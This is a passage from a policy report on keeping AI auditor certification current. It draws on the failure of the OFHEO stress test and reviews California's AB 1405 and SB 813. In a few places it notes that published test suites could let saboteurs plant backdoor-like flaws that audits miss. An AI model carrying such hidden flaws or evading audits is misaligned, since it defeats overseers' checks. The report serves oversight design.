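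These are averages. In the illustrative case, an auditor who took the examination just before a revision would be untested on 18 classes by the time the certificate was about to expire. The four discoveries described above came within 17 months, or nearly three a year, and the real rate could be higher because they are only a selection. An auditor certified for three years in January 2025 would still be certified in October 2026 without having been tested on any of them.

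Annual re-examination needn't repeat every test. A short supplement on the newest classes of flaw would reduce the delay for those classes and cost less. After an incident like the one in July 2026, a realistic test may take a long time to build, but the certifier can at least warn certificate holders immediately and add the missing class to the certificate's stated exclusions.

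## Why certification stays tied to old threats, and the rules that can prevent it

A certifier may know that its tests are out of date and still find them very hard to change. An American financial regulator was in roughly this position before the 2008 crisis, and economists have since worked out how much difference an update would have made.

### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. In 1992 Congress created a supervisor for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to develop a stress test of whether each had enough capital to survive ten years of heavy loan losses and adverse interest rates. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test. When it came into force in 2002, three prominent economists concluded in the series *Fannie Mae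 Papers* that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that forecast defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its forecasting formula from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To separate errors in the formula from errors in predicting the economy, Frame and colleagues ran the formula with the actual house prices and interest rates. It still predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual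 rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

One reason was that loans with small deposits had become much riskier. In the older data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the formula every quarter from the latest seven years of data, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. They also tried adding information OFHEO had left out, such as local unemployment and county house prices.

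They then ran the ten-year test with each version. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed.

| Version of the formula | Projected losses first exceed 0.45% | Projected losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO left it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.7% |

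OFHEO's version produced a warning only in the quarter of the collapse. Simply re-estimating it would have produced the warning nine months earlier. The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise for ten quarters before falling 11% from their peak, but they fell 18%. With the real fall and the best formula, projected losses would have exceeded the minimum two years before the collapse.

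Even with an updated formula, the test would have covered only loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The improved test implied that the companies could have survived with no capital at all if the same crash had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. A certifier that keeps improving its tests for known kinds of flaw has a similar problem with new kinds.

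Frame and colleagues give two explanations for why OFHEO didn't update the formula. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to apply, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any material change also meant another round of public rulemaking. OFHEO could still make changes, as it did with technical amendments in December 2006, but it left the formula alone.

The other explanation is political. OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced. Frame and colleagues infer that staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the companies.

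### Five reasons to keep an old test

A certification scheme for AI auditors could stay tied to old threats for similar reasons and some others. An outsider can look for signs of each reason in the scheme's records.

If a law requires auditors to meet the 2027 edition of a standard, that edition stays in force even after technical experts publish a better one, until legislators amend the law. The law could refer to "the latest edition" instead, but legislators may not want to let a private body change people's legal duties without a vote.

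Auditors also invest in passing the existing test. A firm that has trained its staff and built its tools around three classes of flaw has to spend money when examiners add a fourth, and a newcomer might be better at finding flaws of the new class. Established firms therefore have a reason to resist change, as some antivirus vendors did when they defended a list of malware that was easy to detect. It is a bad sign if certified firms regularly oppose new classes in their responses to consultations, or if nearly everyone passes, although a high pass rate could also mean that auditors have improved.

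Following an old test can protect developers in court. An earlier version of a California law on AI auditors, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers an affirmative defence: they could escape liability by showing that an approved private body had certified their model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. The final law makes an audit under an identified standard only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

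Strong protection for auditors who follow the standard discourages them from doing anything new. They are safe if they do exactly what it lists, but if they look further, they may find something the developer would rather not know. If this is happening, audit reports will contain no tests beyond the required ones, and auditors will respond to every missed flaw by pointing out that they complied with the standard.

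Certifiers and their customers also want comparable scores, and the simplest way to get them is to keep the test the same. The records will then show the same test models every year and scores rising slowly towards the maximum. This is probably the easiest problem to solve, because a new suite can reuse some models from the old one to keep scores comparable.

A test shared by several states is the hardest to update. Each state may suspect that a proposed class of flaw is aimed at its own developers, or may not want to reveal that it knows about the flaw. If ten states each have an independent 90% chance of approving a change, it passes about 35% of the time when all ten must agree and about 99% of the time when seven votes are enough. Real states don't decide independently, but a unanimity rule still makes updating harder. When updates stall, minutes will show proposals that technical experts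 approved but governments repeatedly deferred. States may also start adding their own national tests while the shared suite stays the same.

### The case for stability

OFHEO had sensible reasons for publishing its formula. In 1999 its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress that the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements and that investors needed to be able to evaluate the model.

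AI auditors could fairly ask for the same. A firm might lose most of its business if it failed an examination that changed without notice. Small firms would struggle most to pay for new training and tools several times a year. Frequent changes also make it hard to tell whether auditors are improving.

Stability also protects a test from people who want to rewrite it in their own favour. If OFHEO could have changed its formula quickly, the two influential companies it regulated might have pressed for a more lenient one. In an agreement between states, a government could propose testing for a class of flaw that only its rival's auditors are unprepared for.

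However, most of these concerns are about how a test changes. A certifier can announce revision dates, fees and marking rules years ahead without revealing the held-out classes. Full disclosure also has drawbacks. Frame and colleagues argue that it turned OFHEO's test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the formula didn't capture. Similarly, if a test suite were fully published, a saboteur could plant flaws that it doesn't cover.

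### What California asks of AI auditors

California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, both administered by the state's Government Operations Agency.

The first, AB 1405, sets up a register that anyone selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California must join from 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a model needs to comply with state law. Someone who searches a model for a backdoor might not be conducting a covered audit. An earlier draft of the companion law, SB 813, was closer to this report's subject, because it defined such an audit as a check on whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety or security.

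AB 1405 has detailed rules on independence. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The bill also requires a firm to ensure that each audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and abilities, but it sets no examination. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards count as meeting the rules on both independence and skill. Those standards require competence, but an accountancy licence is little evidence that someone can find a hidden objective in an AI model.

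A more promising rule requires each auditor to describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. That description could become something like the technical justification that nuclear inspectors write, although auditors may redact trade secrets.

SB 813 adds a voluntary second tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no interval. Each IVO must report on its methods every year. An early draft would have approved private bodies for three years at a time, but the final law sets no expiry date for approvals.

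On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the register during 2027, more than a year ahead of the original deadline.

The order also convened a panel of four experts, whose recommendations Newsom released on 18 November. CalMatters reports that the panel wants California to license IVOs and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or technical expertise. According to Random Lengths News, the state would also set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom presented the plan as a response to a federal government that leaves AI companies to police themselves. Most of the plan would need new legislation.

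| Measure | Status | Evidence of skill at the start | Renewed evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Firm must assign competent staff; no examination | None; annual fee, and updates within 90 days of a material change |
| SB 813 | Law; voluntary | Applicant must show expertise under criteria not yet written | Annual report on methods; no re-examination |
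| Panel's recommendations | Proposal | Licence | State could revoke it if expertise lapses |

Neither law requires auditors to prove their skill again at fixed intervals. The panel's proposal comes closest, but a state can revoke a licence for lost expertise only if it can detect the loss. The agency may not need a new law to add regular examinations, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further professional standards on competence and SB 813 leaves it to write most of the criteria for IVOs.

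### Licensed verifiers or a standards board

Supporters of licensed private verifiers include Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who sat on Newsom's panel, and Fathom, an organisation that Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the bill. One argument for these verifiers is that they can hire specialists and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Under the early drafts of SB 813, each verifier would have submitted its own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks. Verifiers could then have tried different methods, and so had different blind spots.

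Developers may choose the most lenient verifier, so a body that adds a demanding test for a new class of flaw may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but auditors may still hope for repeat business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

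The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This would largely remove the incentive to be lenient, but it wouldn't keep the examination up to date. If every licensed auditor had passed the same outdated test, they might all miss the same flaws, no matter which one the state assigned.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who maintains the standards. It argues that writing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and people ignore them, and it proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board instead. The revised version (2025) also argues that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and that regulation is often poorly adapted to the problem.

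A state's board could set and revise the examination while licensed auditors remain free to choose their methods. American financial auditing already divides the work in a similar way. According to NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, private bodies lead in writing the standards, while regulators contribute and oversee the process. NTIA considers this arrangement relatively effective, though not beyond criticism.

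A board could still fall under the influence of established auditors and developers, since they have much of the expertise it needs. It should therefore include people who discover new flaws for a living and don't sell audits.

California came fairly close to creating such a board. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version of SB 813 that would have created a standing commission to develop standards for AI audits. Legislators later removed the commission. The agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't say how often these groups must meet.

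### Rules that keep a certificate current

Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard. A certificate with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, whereas OFHEO's formula stayed in force. In the earlier example, six of the ten untested classes of flaw were due to the age of three-year certificates. But renewing a certificate on an unchanged test achieves little, so the test suite should expire too. A suite could lapse after 18 months unless the technical body replaced it or published its reasons for keeping it. To avoid leaving a country without certified auditors, the certifier could extend existing certificates by a few months with a visible warning.

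A duty to review the rules is weaker, though still useful. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The department therefore has to consider regularly whether the law is out of date, but legislators can ignore its recommendations.

Besides architectures, certificates should list the classes of flaw and the training recipes on which the auditor was tested, with the date. This takes almost no work, and even if every attempt to update the test has failed, a government can compare the list with recent discoveries and see what is missing. The list may help a saboteur, but it can name only the classes that are already public and give just the number of held-out ones. The main weakness is that people may look at the certificate without reading the list.

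The most important safeguard is to let a technical body change the tests without reopening the law or treaty. Legislators or treaty negotiators would set the examination's purpose, the notice period and the right of appeal, and the technical body would choose which flaws the examination includes. Adding a class of flaw should be easier than removing one, because an unnecessary class mostly wastes money, while a missing one can leave a dangerous flaw undetected. In an agreement between states, a new class could be added automatically unless, say, two thirds of the members objected within 60 days. This would prevent a single state from blocking a test that its own auditors were likely to fail, although a government might refuse to sign an agreement that gave it so little control.

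Suspending auditors for every flaw they miss would give them good reason to avoid difficult audits or hide their mistakes. An auditor who finds 90% of flaws in known classes has a 65% chance of missing at least one when auditing ten models with one such flaw each. Under this rule, most busy auditors would eventually lose their certificates.

When an auditor misses a flaw, the certifier should first check whether it was within the certificate's scope. If it was, the auditor should promptly retake the test for that class of flaw, and be suspended if they fail or if their records show that they ignored clear evidence. If the flaw was novel, missing it does not prove that the auditor was incompetent. The certifier should warn certificate holders and ask the technical body to consider adding a new class. Both kinds of miss belong in a public record, because a certifier can learn from them only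 if auditors report them.

None of this will work if the certifier can't afford to build new tests. AB 1405 limits registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and the agency can spend them only when the Legislature approves. OFHEO also depended on legislators for its annual funding. A certifier with several years of guaranteed funding could add a test that powerful companies disliked without putting its next budget at risk.
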